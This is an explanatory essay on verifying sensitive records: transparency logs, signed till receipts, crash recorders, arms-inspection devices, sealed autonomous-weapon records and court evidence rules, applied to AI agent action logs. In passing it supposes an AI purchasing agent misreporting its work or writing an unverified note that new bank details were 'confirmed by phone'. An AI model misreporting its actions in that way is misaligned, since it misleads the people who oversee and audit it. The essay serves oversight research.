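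Most of the visitors probably meant no harm, and some of the lookups came from a company that sells warnings about dangerous sites. But one machine, on a network known for ignoring abuse complaints, tried 30 ports (the numbered entry points to a server's programs). A sample of 11 names cannot show how common such scans are. *Uninvited Guests* (Kondracki, 2022) gives a better idea. The study obtained 4,657 certificates, recorded 1.5 million web requests in ten weeks, and identified 105 malicious campaigns among the visitors.

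The logs also help people guess domain names that are not in them. Scheitle and colleagues took the most common subdomains from the logs, such as "webmail" and "api", and added them to other companies' domains. They found 18.8 million working names, 17.7 million of which were missing from a large public list of known names. But the logs helped defenders too. A simple search of the logs for names imitating five well-known services found more than 126,000 probable phishing sites, including 63,000 that posed as Apple.

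### Why the logs show full names

Certificate authorities worried from the beginning that public logs would reveal private domain names. Symantec ran a log called Deneb that hid subdomains, and engineers drafted rules that would let any log show a placeholder for the private part of a name. Browsers never accepted entries with hidden names as meeting their requirements.

Critics objected that redaction would prevent the check that the logs exist for. From an entry for "[hidden].example.com", the manufacturer could tell that somebody had issued a certificate under its domain, but not whether the certificate was for the supplier portal or for a server the company never had. To find out, the manufacturer would have to ask the authority, whose honesty the log is meant to test. Browsers would also have needed extra rules for matching a redacted entry to a full certificate, and authorities could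 get each of those rules wrong.

Companies had other ways to hide a name, which made redaction less pressing. A wildcard certificate for \*.example.com covers every subdomain without listing any, although anyone who steals its key can impersonate all of them. A company can also create a private certificate authority for its internal computers. Chrome does not require logging of certificates from an authority the company has installed on its own machines, so those names stay private, but outsiders' browsers will not accept the certificates.

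### Messaging keys: a public log of hidden names

Encrypted messaging apps have the same problem as websites. When Alice first writes to Bob, her phone requests Bob's public key from the service. A dishonest or hacked service could send its own key instead and read the messages. A public log of everyone's keys would expose the substitution, but it would also reveal who uses the app.

Plain hashes of phone numbers are too easy to guess, and with a keyed hash Bob would need the key to check his own entry, which would also let him look for everyone else's. *Key transparency* solves this with a verifiable random function. The service uses a secret key to turn each phone number into a random-looking value, and can also produce a proof that the value is correct. Anyone can check a proof with the matching public key, but only the service can compute the values. A check works like this:

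1. The service computes the value for Bob's number. This value fixes the one place in the tree where Bob's entry can be.
2. It stores a commitment to Bob's encryption key there and publishes the tree's root.
3. Bob's phone asks for his entry. It receives the key, the proof for his number and the hashes that lead to the root.
4. The phone checks all of this and confirms that it created the key.
5. Alice's phone makes the same request for Bob's number. If both phones see the same root, Alice has the same key that Bob checked.
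6. An outside auditor confirms that each new tree preserves the entries of the previous one. The auditor sees only random-looking values and commitments.

WhatsApp introduced such a directory in 2023, and Cloudflare has audited it since 2024. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, extended the method to Messenger in late 2025. It is probably easier to find out who uses WhatsApp through the app's ordinary contact search than through the log. In 2025, researchers at the University of Vienna identified 3.5 billion accounts by submitting phone numbers to that search. A service that hides names in its log also has to limit such searches.

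### Software signing: developers' names in public

Sigstore, a free service for signing software, takes the opposite approach. A developer logs in with an email or GitHub account, receives a certificate that is valid for ten minutes, and signs a hash of the program. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and the certificate. The log's timestamp shows that the developer signed before the certificate expired. Developers can also search the log for signatures in their name that they did not make.

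The certificate contains the developer's email address, and Sigstore's signing tool displays a warning that nobody can remove the address from the log later. If an automated build does the signing, the certificate identifies the code repository and the build instructions instead. These details are mostly public already for open-source software, but publishing them for a private project would reveal its name and every release date, even if the code stayed secret.

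GitHub therefore puts signatures for public repositories in the public log, while private repositories use a separate GitHub service that has no public log. A customer who receives the private software can still verify its signature. But if somebody misused GitHub's service to sign a false version, the real developer would have no public log in which to find it. Speranza, a 2023 research design, is meant to avoid this choice between privacy and public logging. The certificate would contain a commitment to the developer's identity, and a zero-knowledge proof would show that this identity matches that of the person authorised to publish the package.

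### Which of these conditions AI action logs share

Certificate Transparency worked because a few browser makers could refuse unlogged certificates, and websites depend on browsers accepting their certificates. Some of an agent's actions have a similar gatekeeper. A bank, for example, could require a log receipt with every payment order, as Figuera suggested. But other actions don't need anyone's acceptance, so nobody is in a position to demand a receipt when an agent reads a confidential file or misreports its work to a manager. Gatekeepers can also be slow. Chrome took five years after RFC 6962 to require logging for all new certificates.

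Action logs mostly don't meet the second condition, that the contents can be public. Zhang could spot the certificates for 1.1.1.1, which the address's owner had missed, because anyone could read them. If the software company published only hashes of its records, strangers could not see that record 3 was falsely marked "approved". Only someone who was allowed to read the record and knew what really happened could notice the error.

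The finance director has as strong a reason to check the log as a domain owner does, and key transparency could let her do it. The software company could file every approval under a value computed from the approver's name, and her phone could check each evening that the entries under her value match what she approved. The bank and the courts would reject any approval filed elsewhere, so she would notice any approval that the recorder had invented in her name.

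Cloudflare's experience suggests that such alerts must be few. A person who approves five payments a day can check five entries, but nobody will read a notice for every file that an agent opens. The scheme also protects only people whose names the format uses to file entries. The real supplier, whose bank details the agent replaced, would recognise the false account number at once, but would see the entry only if the software company also filed it under the supplier's name and told the supplier that the log existed.

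## How do tax offices, vehicle regulators and arms inspectors check sensitive records?

Website certificates are public, but a café does not want rivals to see its sales, and no government will show inspectors the inside of a nuclear warhead. Tax offices, vehicle regulators and arms inspectors still have to check this kind of sensitive information, often when the people supplying it have a reason to lie. They have different rules about what to publish, what to keep secret and who may inspect the records.

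### A receipt from an Austrian café

A business that takes cash can evade tax by deleting sales from its till. Since April 2017, Austrian tills have had to sign every cash sale and link it to the previous one. The Austrian Finance Ministry's *Registrierkassensicherheitsverordnung* (2015) lists what the till must sign. RIS's *Detailed Specifications* (2015), a technical annex on the government's legal database, defines the format in enough detail for any programmer to write a checker.

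Suppose a café sells a lunch at 12:14 on Monday 9 March 2026, for €14 in food and €4 in drinks. Its till puts together the following parts:

| Part | On this receipt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Label | R1-AT1 | Identifies the algorithms and the firm that issued the café's certificate |
| Till | CAFE-01 | Tells the café's tills apart |
| Receipt number | 1042 | Counts upwards by one |
| Time | 2026-03-09, 12:14:05 | Dates the sale, by the till's clock |
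| Sales by tax rate | €4.00, €14.00 and three zeros | Shows the tax due |
| Running total | Encrypted | Holds all the till's cash sales so far, here €96,318 |
| Certificate | A serial number | Leads to the key for checking the signature |
| Link | 8 bytes | The start of the hash of signed receipt 1041 |

The till sends these parts to a signing device, such as a smart card, which the café has bought from a certificate provider and registered with the tax office. The till then prints the parts and the signature on the receipt as a QR code. To check the receipt, a program would do the following:

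1. It scans the code and splits off the last part, which is the signature.
2. It reads the label to find out which signature method the till used.
3. It finds the certificate through its serial number and checks the signature over the other parts.
4. If it has the café's decryption key, it hashes the till's name and the receipt number, uses the first 16 bytes as the starting value for the cipher, and decrypts the running total.
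5. If it also has the café's log, it hashes signed receipt 1041 and compares the first 8 bytes with the link.

A *customer* can complete the first three steps. These steps confirm that the café's device signed the receipt, but not that the café kept the receipt in its log.

A *competitor* can do the same, and can learn more by buying a second lunch. If the receipt at the same time on Tuesday is number 1310, the till has issued 268 receipts in a day. Some may be for cancellations or staff training, which the till must also sign. Guessing €20 per receipt, the competitor can estimate that the café takes about €5,400 a day. Encrypting the running total hides the exact figure, but the competitor can still estimate it from the receipt numbers.

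A *tax inspector* can complete all five steps, because the café has to give the tax office its decryption key when it registers the device. An inspector who bought both lunches can decrypt both totals. If the second total is €101,946, receipts 1043 to 1310 in the café's log must add up to €5,628. The café must be able to export that log at any time in the published format.

The link is only 8 bytes long, which keeps the printed code small. The café would still need around 10<sup>19</sup> attempts to replace an old receipt without changing the link in the next one, nearly all of them requiring a new signature from the device.

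### Deleted sales and restored tills

But the café owns the signing device, so it does not have to match the old links. On Monday night it could delete a few sales, renumber the rest and sign the whole day again. The new log would pass every internal check, like the log the administrator rewrote in the invoice dispute.

An easier way is to run the till's software on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole state the owner can save and restore. The café saves the state at noon, sells lunches for two hours, and restores the noon version. The lunches disappear from the log, and the next sale links correctly to the last one before noon. The regulation builds the chain from the last signature stored in the till's own log and does not require the signing device to keep a count that would expose the missing sales.

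A single surviving customer receipt from those two hours would still prove the deletion, because it has a number, a link and a running total that the new log cannot reproduce. Austrian law requires customers to take their receipts out of the shop, so each customer holds a small piece of the log that the café can no longer change.

Three members of parliament asked the government why it had not dealt with the virtual-machine trick (Kainz, Kolm and Fürtbauer 2026, *Registrierkasse*). The finance minister replied that the signing device and the duty to take receipts together ensure that any manipulation is detected (Marterbauer 2026). That claim is too strong, because detection depends on somebody keeping a receipt and somebody else comparing it with the log. The tax authorities made 13,290 checks in 2025, so they reached at most one in 30 of the roughly 400,000 businesses covered.

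There is little evidence on actual cheating. The Austrian Finance Ministry's *Office for Combating Fraud brought more than 154 million euros* describes a dealer who sold three till programs to restaurants. Two deleted sales afterwards and renumbered the rest to hide the gaps from auditors. The third recorded sales as tips and passed on only 10% of them to the sales table. Investigators pursued 24 large cases and claimed about €12.6 million. In March 2025, a Vienna court fined the dealer €2 million. The ministry does not mention whether those tills signed their receipts. If they did, renumbering would have left traces on customers' receipts, but a sale falsely recorded as a tip would have been signed as a tip from the start.

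Marterbauer's figures include 2,380 penalties from 2020 to 2025 for breaches of the record-keeping and receipt rules. The average penalty in 2025 was about €1,400. Judging by the minister's categories, no penalty was solely for falsifying records with software. Such fraud could still have been punished through the 341 penalties that also involved other tax offences, or by the criminal courts, whose judgments the ministry does not count. It is therefore unclear from these figures whether the signatures deter fraud or fail to reveal it.

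The cost is easier to estimate. Kainz and colleagues, citing the ministry, estimate that a simple till with the protection cost €400 to €1,000, before maintenance and updates. At that price, one till for each of 400,000 businesses would have cost €160 million to €400 million. Marterbauer has no data on the actual total, but notes that the constitutional court did not consider the expense disproportionate for small firms.

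A published format is also slow to change once so many tills depend on it. The Austrian Finance Ministry's *Textgegenüberstellung* (2026) proposed in February that sales taxed at 4.9% share an existing field with sales taxed at 19%. This would avoid adding a field to every receipt, but the signed amounts alone would no longer show which of the two rates applied.

### Germany's certified module

German rules require tills to be protected by a separate module certified by the Federal Office for Information Security. The module numbers each transaction itself, and the numbering must make gaps visible. If a café erased two hours of sales by restoring its till to noon, the module's counter would still include them, and an inspector could see the gap without finding a customer's receipt.

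The tax administration also publishes an export format, DSFinV-K, so inspectors can use the same program to read tills from every manufacturer. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. As in Austria, the sales figures remain private even though the method is public.

Austria decided against certification. Marterbauer explains that it would have taken too long and that testing bodies could not have coped with the number of businesses. The government also wanted firms to be free to choose any suitable system. Allowing this freedom meant giving up the module's independent count, so Austria now relies more heavily on customers.

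A certified module cannot record a sale that the till never sends to it. The German Finance Ministry's draft bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Kassenpflicht* (2026), would make it a crime to use or sell software that withholds sales from the module or alters them later, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The bill would also make electronic tills compulsory for businesses with turnover above €100,000, because German businesses may still use a plain cash drawer with no electronic record. DStV, the German tax advisers' association, cites an estimate of about 114,800 such drawers and objects that many belong to small or mobile businesses.

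The ministry expects one-off costs to business of about €99 million. Even if all of that were spent on replacing the drawers, it would come to about €860 each. The ministry also expects businesses to save €89 million a year, mainly by replacing paper receipts with digital ones. Its June draft would drop the duty to issue a receipt for sales of up to €30, at least until electronic receipts become compulsory. Most café sales fall below that amount, so the change would remove the kind of evidence that Austria depends on. Losing it would matter less in Germany where the module has counted the sale, but not where the till bypassed the module. According to BDO (2026), the cabinet adopted a revised version on 23 September 2026, which still has to pass parliament.

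### Crash recorders: anyone can buy the reader

Most modern cars contain an event data recorder, usually inside the airbag control unit. It continually overwrites a few seconds of data and saves them when the car crashes. In the United States, a federal regulation, 49 CFR Part 563, governs what it saves. The regulation doesn't require carmakers to install a recorder, but any recorder in a new light vehicle has to comply with it.

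Part 563 requires 15 data elements, including the car's speed, throttle and brake use during the five seconds before the crash, whether the driver wore a seat belt, and how sharply the car slowed. The regulation also sets how accurate each measurement must be and how often the recorder must take it. If an airbag inflates, the recorder must lock the data so that a later event cannot overwrite them. In December 2024 the regulator extended the pre-crash recording period to 20 seconds, originally for cars built from September 2027.

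The regulation lets each carmaker choose how the recorder stores these values, but the carmaker must ensure that a tool for reading them is on sale within 90 days of the first sale of the vehicle. An insurer, a police force or an injured pedestrian's expert can buy the tool without the carmaker's permission. Bosch sells the most widely used tool.

This arrangement is less open than Austria's. The list of data is public and the tool that reads the data is for sale, but the carmaker and the toolmaker can keep secret how the tool converts stored bytes into "62 miles an hour". Two opposing experts may therefore use the same closed program, and an error in it would mislead both. In the invoice dispute, the equivalent would be a checker that the manufacturer could buy but not write for itself.

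Anyone with the tool and the car could read the data, so Congress restricted access by law. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. Other people may retrieve them only if one of five conditions applies:

- a court or another authority with jurisdiction has authorised it;
- the owner or lessee has consented;
- federal safety investigators need them for an authorised investigation;
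- they help decide or arrange an emergency medical response;
- researchers use them for traffic safety and do not disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle's number.

European law, by contrast, requires new cars to have a recorder but forbids it to store the last four digits of the vehicle's identification number or anything else that identifies the car or its owner. National authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis. This protects drivers better against mass collection, but connecting a record to a particular car then requires other evidence, such as proof of who removed the record and when.

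The US rule has three main weaknesses. First, it requires no hash or signature, so the data do not show whether somebody changed them. Repair firms openly offer to erase crash data from airbag units so that garages can reuse them. Second, even unaltered data can be wrong. The recorder usually calculates speed from the rotation of the wheels, so it may report too low a speed when the brakes have locked them. Third, the 15 elements date from a time when people did all the driving, and they do not show whether driver-assistance software was steering. Carmakers record that in their own formats.

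The privacy law has a similar gap. It covers only the crash recorder, so it does little for drivers whose cars send similar data elsewhere. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting drivers' locations through the car's internet connection, as often as every three seconds, and selling location and driving data without proper consent. General Motors agreed to stop giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

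The act's most useful idea for AI logs may be ownership. If a law gave the manufacturer ownership of the records its purchasing agent creates, the software company could not treat access as optional. But the manufacturer would also need a right to copies, because its records are on the software company's servers, whereas a car owner has physical possession of the recorder.

### A device that answers yes or no

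Arms inspectors face a harder problem. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads. An inspector has to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead and not a dummy. A radiation detector could do this, but its readings would also reveal details of the warhead's design, which the host country must keep secret from rivals and, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from countries without nuclear weapons.

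An information barrier is a device that measures a warhead and reveals only whether it passes. The detector and a small computer sit inside a shielded box. The computer compares the reading with limits both sides agreed in advance, lights a green or red lamp, and erases the reading. The design can be completely public because only the details of the warhead are secret.

The host needs to be sure that the box does not store the reading or leak it, for instance by a faint radio signal. The inspector needs to be sure that the host has not rigged the lamp to turn green for a dummy. Whoever has the box last can tamper with it. A host will rarely let a device leave the site after it has measured a real warhead, so the inspector usually cannot take it away to examine it.

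Britain and Norway worked on this together from 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain playing the inspector without nuclear weapons. They used a cobalt source in place of the warhead so that both teams could work freely without handling secrets. They designed the information barrier together because each side would have been suspicious of one the other had designed alone.

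If the host supplies ten identical boxes, the inspector can pick one at random for the measurement and take several of the others home to dismantle. A single rigged box would probably not be used for the measurement, and the inspector would discover the tampering if all ten were rigged. This works only if nobody can alter the chosen box between selection and measurement, so both sides have to seal it and watch it.

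Modern chips are particularly hard to check because nobody can inspect billions of transistors for a hidden switch. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. It has only a few thousand transistors, and chips made decades ago are unlikely to contain a trick meant for a warhead inspection. A chip that attests to an agent's payment gateway, as in TRACE, is far too complex to inspect this way.

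### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a way to check a warhead without recording the secret. Their method, a physical form of zero-knowledge proof, compares the warhead with a reference that the inspector already has reason to trust, such as one picked at random from a deployed missile.

Behind the warhead stands a grid of detectors, in which neutrons leave bubbles that people can count without electronics. The procedure, with invented numbers for one detector, is as follows:

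1. The two sides agree that a genuine warhead should produce a final count of 1,000 bubbles.
2. The host knows privately that 700 neutrons will pass through a genuine warhead and leave a bubble at this point, so it loads the detector with 300 bubbles in advance.
3. The host prepares several such grids, all supposedly identical. The inspector decides at random which grid goes behind the reference and which behind the warhead under test.
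4. Both sides send neutrons through each object and count the bubbles.

For two genuine warheads, every detector shows about 1,000 bubbles, so the inspector sees a uniform grid that does not show the design. If the host had replaced dense metal with something lighter, more neutrons might pass through, perhaps 780, and the count would rise to 1,080. The host randomly varies the number of preloaded bubbles by a suitable amount so that the noise in the counts does not reveal the preload of 300.

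A cheating host could prepare one grid to fit the dummy, but the counts would be wrong if the inspector put that grid behind the real reference. With an even chance of being caught in each round, a host who tried this five times would have a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection.

The test protects secret information only if the two objects match. If they don't, the difference between 1,080 and 1,000 reveals something about how they differ. A slightly misaligned warhead also reveals information, so an honest host has to be sure of the alignment before the test starts.

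The original paper relied on computer simulations. In 2016 a Princeton-led group showed with bubble detectors that the method could distinguish arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. A group at MIT developed another method, which identifies particular isotopes and uses a secret piece of foil to hide the warhead's composition. It tested the physics on uranium stand-ins in 2018. These experiments show that the measurements can work in a laboratory, but not that two hostile governments would accept the equipment. Inspectors also cannot find undeclared warheads through comparison.

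### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

Weapons that choose their own targets give arms inspectors a problem much closer to that of checking an action log. A drone that fires on a person's command may look exactly like one that fires on its own, and changing one into the other may take only new software. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a way to check a ban on autonomous weapons. The two physicists wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for such a ban.

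They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon contains no autonomous mode, and thought that states would refuse to let inspectors search the software anyway. So they proposed to verify afterwards that a person had ordered a particular attack. The state would keep a full record of each attack, and a treaty organisation would hold only its hash. The system would work like this:

1. The state registers every remotely operated weapon. The treaty organisation inspects a recorder on each control console and another on each weapon. Gubrud and Altmann call these "glass boxes", because their hardware and software would be open to examination, unlike a black box.
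2. The operator and the commander unlock the weapon with physical keys that contain their identity codes.
3. The console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands, the commands and the identity codes. The few moments up to and including the order to attack become the primary record, which stays with the state.
4. The glass box on the console hashes that record and adds the time of the order. The hash and the time together form a "use of force identifier".
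5. The console sends the identifier to the glass box on the weapon, which stores it. That box also detects the shot, notes the time, and hashes data from the weapon itself.
6. Inspectors visit periodically, check the glass boxes and copy the identifiers into the treaty organisation's archive.
7. If evidence later suggests that a weapon acted by itself, the organisation asks the state for the record. The hash shows whether anyone has altered it, and the state reveals selected details to a formal inquiry.

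Suppose the console's box records the order at 14:02:07 and the weapon's box records a shot at 14:02:09. The order came first, and the identifier on the weapon shows that the console and weapon were in contact. A shot at 14:02:05 could not have resulted from that order. Using two recorders also makes missing records easier to notice, since a shot without a matching identifier would stand out.

Besides a button press, the proposal requires the commander to have enough information to judge the target "without relying on machine assessment", and to hold fire otherwise. Gubrud and Altmann criticise the US military's directive on autonomy for requiring an operator to "select" a target without defining the term. If the screen shows one suggested target, the operator might only have to say "Go". Gubrud and Altmann would allow exceptions for systems that shoot down incoming missiles or shells when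 a person could not react in time, but those systems would still need recorders and a responsible supervisor.

### What the seal would leave unproved

Gubrud and Altmann call their design a conceptual sketch. They concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and offer the keys and the video as a trail that would be hard to forge. A state could leave the keys in the console and feed it old footage while software gives the orders, and the hashes would still match. An inspector could make this harder by sealing the camera and the controls along with the box.

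The record also shows little about judgement. An operator who approves 50 targets an hour on a computer's recommendation would produce 50 valid records, each showing a hand on the controls. The inquiry could see what was on the screen, and perhaps that the operator looked at it for four seconds, but somebody would still have to decide whether that counts as human control. The same question would arise if the finance director had given her approval by clicking through a long list of invoices.

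A thief who stole the treaty organisation's archive would find more than the "strings of gibberish" described in the proposal. The hashes would be unreadable, but each identifier also contains the time of an order, and the inspectors would know which console it came from. A stolen archive would therefore show how often each unit attacked, and at what hours. The organisation could reduce this risk by having each glass box hash the time together with the record and a salt, and reveal the time only in an inquiry.

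Selective disclosure would also need more work, because a single hash covers the whole record. The state would have to salt and hash the video, the commands and the identity codes separately to prove who gave the order without revealing how much detail the drone's camera can capture.

The hardest problems are political. The proposal assumes that states will accept inspections if they reveal only tightly limited information at a reasonable cost. In a war, when the records matter most, inspectors may be unable to reach the consoles, and a weapon's glass box may be destroyed along with the weapon. A state could also claim to have lost the record. A guilty state would have reason to lose it rather than produce it, unless the treaty treated a missing record as a violation.

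Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, answer that the records would not be the only check. They argue that routine inspections and national intelligence would reveal any programme large enough to threaten another country's security, and that the risk of discovery would outweigh an uncertain military gain. This is plausible for a large programme, which needs extensive testing, but weaker for a hidden software mode that a state installs on a few hundred approved drones and switches on in the first week of a war.

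### Later work on military AI

Others have looked for limits that inspectors can check from outside. In a 2022 report for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argued that verification is a major obstacle to AI arms control, because software is invisible and easy to change. The options they considered included intrusive inspections, rules about a weapon's physical features or observable behaviour, and controls on computing hardware. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to check from outside, as Gubrud and Altmann also noted, because most have no room for a crew, but it would be much harder to agree on. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, counts around 40 countries with armed uncrewed aircraft, about 30 of which produce them.

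Altmann still defends secure records as a way to prove human control. More than ten years after the first proposal, no treaty has put the idea into practice, so its costs and failure rate are unknown. Two friendly governments could test it without real weapons by fitting glass boxes to unarmed drones, having one team try to fake an operator's order, and seeing whether the other team noticed. Britain and Norway similarly used cobalt in place of plutonium.

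Yonadav Shavit applied a similar idea to AI training in 2023. Chips in a data centre would occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained, and the developer would keep a detailed account of the whole training run. Inspectors would choose some of the chips, hash their snapshots, and have a trusted computer repeat short stretches of the training to check whether the account reproduced the snapshots. The developer could keep its data and model secret from the inspectors.

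Shavit's scheme allows a fuller check than a sealed engagement record does, because an inspector can use a computer to repeat part of a training run but cannot repeat an attack. Replaying can check only part of an agent's payment. An expert could replay the forged email to the purchasing agent and see whether the agent changes the bank details again, but even a perfect replay would not show whether the finance director had given approval.

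## What have courts required when a machine's record is evidence?

If the invoice dispute went to trial, the purchasing agent's log would become an exhibit, and the judge would have three separate questions: whether the log is authentic (that is, whether it is what the party offering it claims it is), whether the process that produced it is reliable, and whether the other side may examine that process.

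A valid hash helps answer only part of the first question. If record 3 matches the root that a witness received on Monday, nobody has changed the record since then. The software company must also show that the record came from the recorder attached to the manufacturer's agent, not from a test system or another customer's agent. The match isn't evidence that the recorder waited for the finance director's answer, and it doesn't give the manufacturer a right to inspect the recorder's code.

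### Authentication under the US rules

US federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have copied. Rule 901 sets a low bar for authenticity. The judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is genuine, and the jury then decides. Three provisions matter most for machine records:

| Rule | What the party has to provide | Applied to record 3 |
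|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | Evidence that describes a process and shows that it produces an accurate result | An engineer testifies about how the recorder captures approvals |
| 902(13) | A qualified person's written certificate to the same effect | The engineer signs a certificate and may not have to appear |
| 902(14) | A qualified person's certificate that a copy matches the original, normally by comparing hashes | A technician certifies that the exported file has the same hash as the file on the company's server |

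The last two have been in force since December 2017. They save the cost of calling a witness to prove something nobody disputes. A party that uses them must give notice and let the other side inspect the record and the certificate, and the other side can still object.

The check under Rule 902(14) compares the copy with a different original than the manufacturer's expert would use. If the technician copied the company's database on Wednesday, both hashes would be computed from data that included Tuesday's edit, and the certificate would be true. Only a hash made before the edit and obtained from outside the company would reveal the change.

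Critics say Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authentication with reliability because it calls for an accurate result in a rule about authenticity. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, addresses this criticism and examines federal opinions from 2020 to April 2026 to see what courts would lose without the rule. An earlier memorandum for the rules committee warned that abolishing the rule might make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

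### An agent's word for it

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Courts exclude it, with many exceptions, because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. Under the federal rules only a person can make a "statement", so courts generally don't treat automatic output as hearsay.

That made sense for thermometers, but suppose the purchasing agent had added a note to record 4: "new bank details confirmed with the supplier by phone". If a clerk had written the note, the company would need a hearsay exception to use it as proof that the call took place. Because an AI agent wrote it, the company needs no exception. The note isn't expert opinion either, because confirming a bank account takes no expertise. The company might get it before the jury by showing little more than that the log is authentic.

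Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, sees a similar gap. He writes in an abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the perpetrator. His article's title indicates that he looks to hearsay law for the solution.

### The history of proposed Rule 707

The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules based its proposal on the rule for expert testimony rather than the rules for hearsay. Its chair, Furman (2026), explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI process. Rule 702 already requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party can avoid that test by calling a witness who "pressed the button"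 on a facial recognition program but doesn't know how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to machine output offered without an expert, if the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person.

The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it subject to changes and 27 opposed it.

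Many of the objections were to the phrase "machine-generated evidence". WLF (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, a group of trial lawyers, worried about the rule's effect on surveillance footage and location data, which courts routinely admit. Other critics worried that poor litigants might have to pay for an expert to get ordinary evidence admitted. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a witness asked whether OpenAI would have to hand over source code or training materials when a case involved a tool built on ChatGPT. Some critics feared instead that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert.

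The Department of Justice opposed a rule on machine-generated evidence, forecasting "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" in a 13-page letter, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. At the committee's May meeting, the department's representative argued that judges can already demand an expert and that the problem has yet to appear in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders are already seeing such evidence. Both accounts may be accurate, because when a lawyer doesn't object to a machine's conclusion, the judge has nothing to rule on and the case won't show up in a search of written opinions.

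The committee then redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of machines, require notice to the other side, and ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee did not publish this version for comment, but held expert panels on it in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put any version of the rule more than three years from taking effect.

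### Would the draft cover an action log?

Owens and Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, both distinguished between a program that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, and one that analyses the copy to identify the owner's key contacts. The second program produces a conclusion, and somebody should have to defend it. By the same reasoning, the draft would not cover a log entry recording that a payment left at 10:02. It probably would cover a language model's report, based on the whole log, that the agent had mistaken a forged email for a real one. The draft would still not cover the agent's note about the phone call, because a clerk could have testified to the call without being an expert.

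Logs could also help a party meet the rule. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. None of these factors requires a hash chain, but an operator with a witnessed log would be better able to address them than one with an editable database.

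A second draft, Rule 901(c), covers evidence fabricated by generative AI. A party that alleges fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe the allegation. The other side would then have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. A root deposited before the dispute would be strong evidence of authenticity. But the draft would not help the finance director, because the administrator typed "approved" by hand. Members of the committee asked why the higher standard should apply only to AI fakes. The committee's reporter replied that AI fakes are easier to make and harder to detect. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

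### The breath-test machine in New Jersey

Courts have more experience with the third question, whether the other side may examine the machine. In *State v. Chun* (2008), 20 people accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath-test machine that New Jersey was introducing statewide. Its manufacturer, Draeger, at first refused to disclose the source code, the human-readable instructions that make up the machine's software. After the state's supreme court sent the issue back for further hearings, two software firms examined the code, one chosen by the defendants and one by Draeger.

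The defendants' firm, Base One, criticised much of the programming. For example, the software averaged the first two readings, then averaged the result with the third, and so on, which gave later readings more weight. It also ignored some measurement errors unless they occurred many times in a row. The court did not accept that such faults made the machine unreliable.

One fault was more serious, and Draeger acknowledged it. The machine normally tests two breaths and requires a third if the results differ too much. The programmers had not left enough memory for the extra readings, so the final figure could be wrong. The court ordered a correction and, until it was made, required courts to recalculate the result by hand in cases with three breaths, using the individual readings on the printed report. This could be done without the code because the machine had recorded its raw measurements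 as well as the final figure.

The court held that the machine was reliable enough to support convictions, subject to conditions. It required the prosecution to produce the main calibration documents in each case and the state to set up a central database of test results that defendants could use. It also lowered the minimum amount of breath for women over 60, many of whom cannot blow hard enough to meet the original minimum. Medical evidence revealed this problem, which a review of the code alone would have missed because the threshold was working as intended.

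Ten years later, in *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the same court ruled out results from machines that had tested more than 20,000 people. Prosecutors had charged a state police sergeant with skipping a temperature check when calibrating the machines and certifying that he had done the check. No examination of the code could have found the problem, because the software was the version the court had approved. The certificates were also authentic, but the person who calibrated the machines had made a false statement in them.

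### DNA software under a protective order

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the prosecution relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a suspect contributed to a mixture of several people's DNA. A laboratory had been unable to interpret the DNA mixture in this case by ordinary methods. Corey Pickett, who was charged with murder, asked to see the source code. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, offered to let the defence's experts read the code and take handwritten notes, but they could not copy it and would owe $1 million if they let any of it leak.

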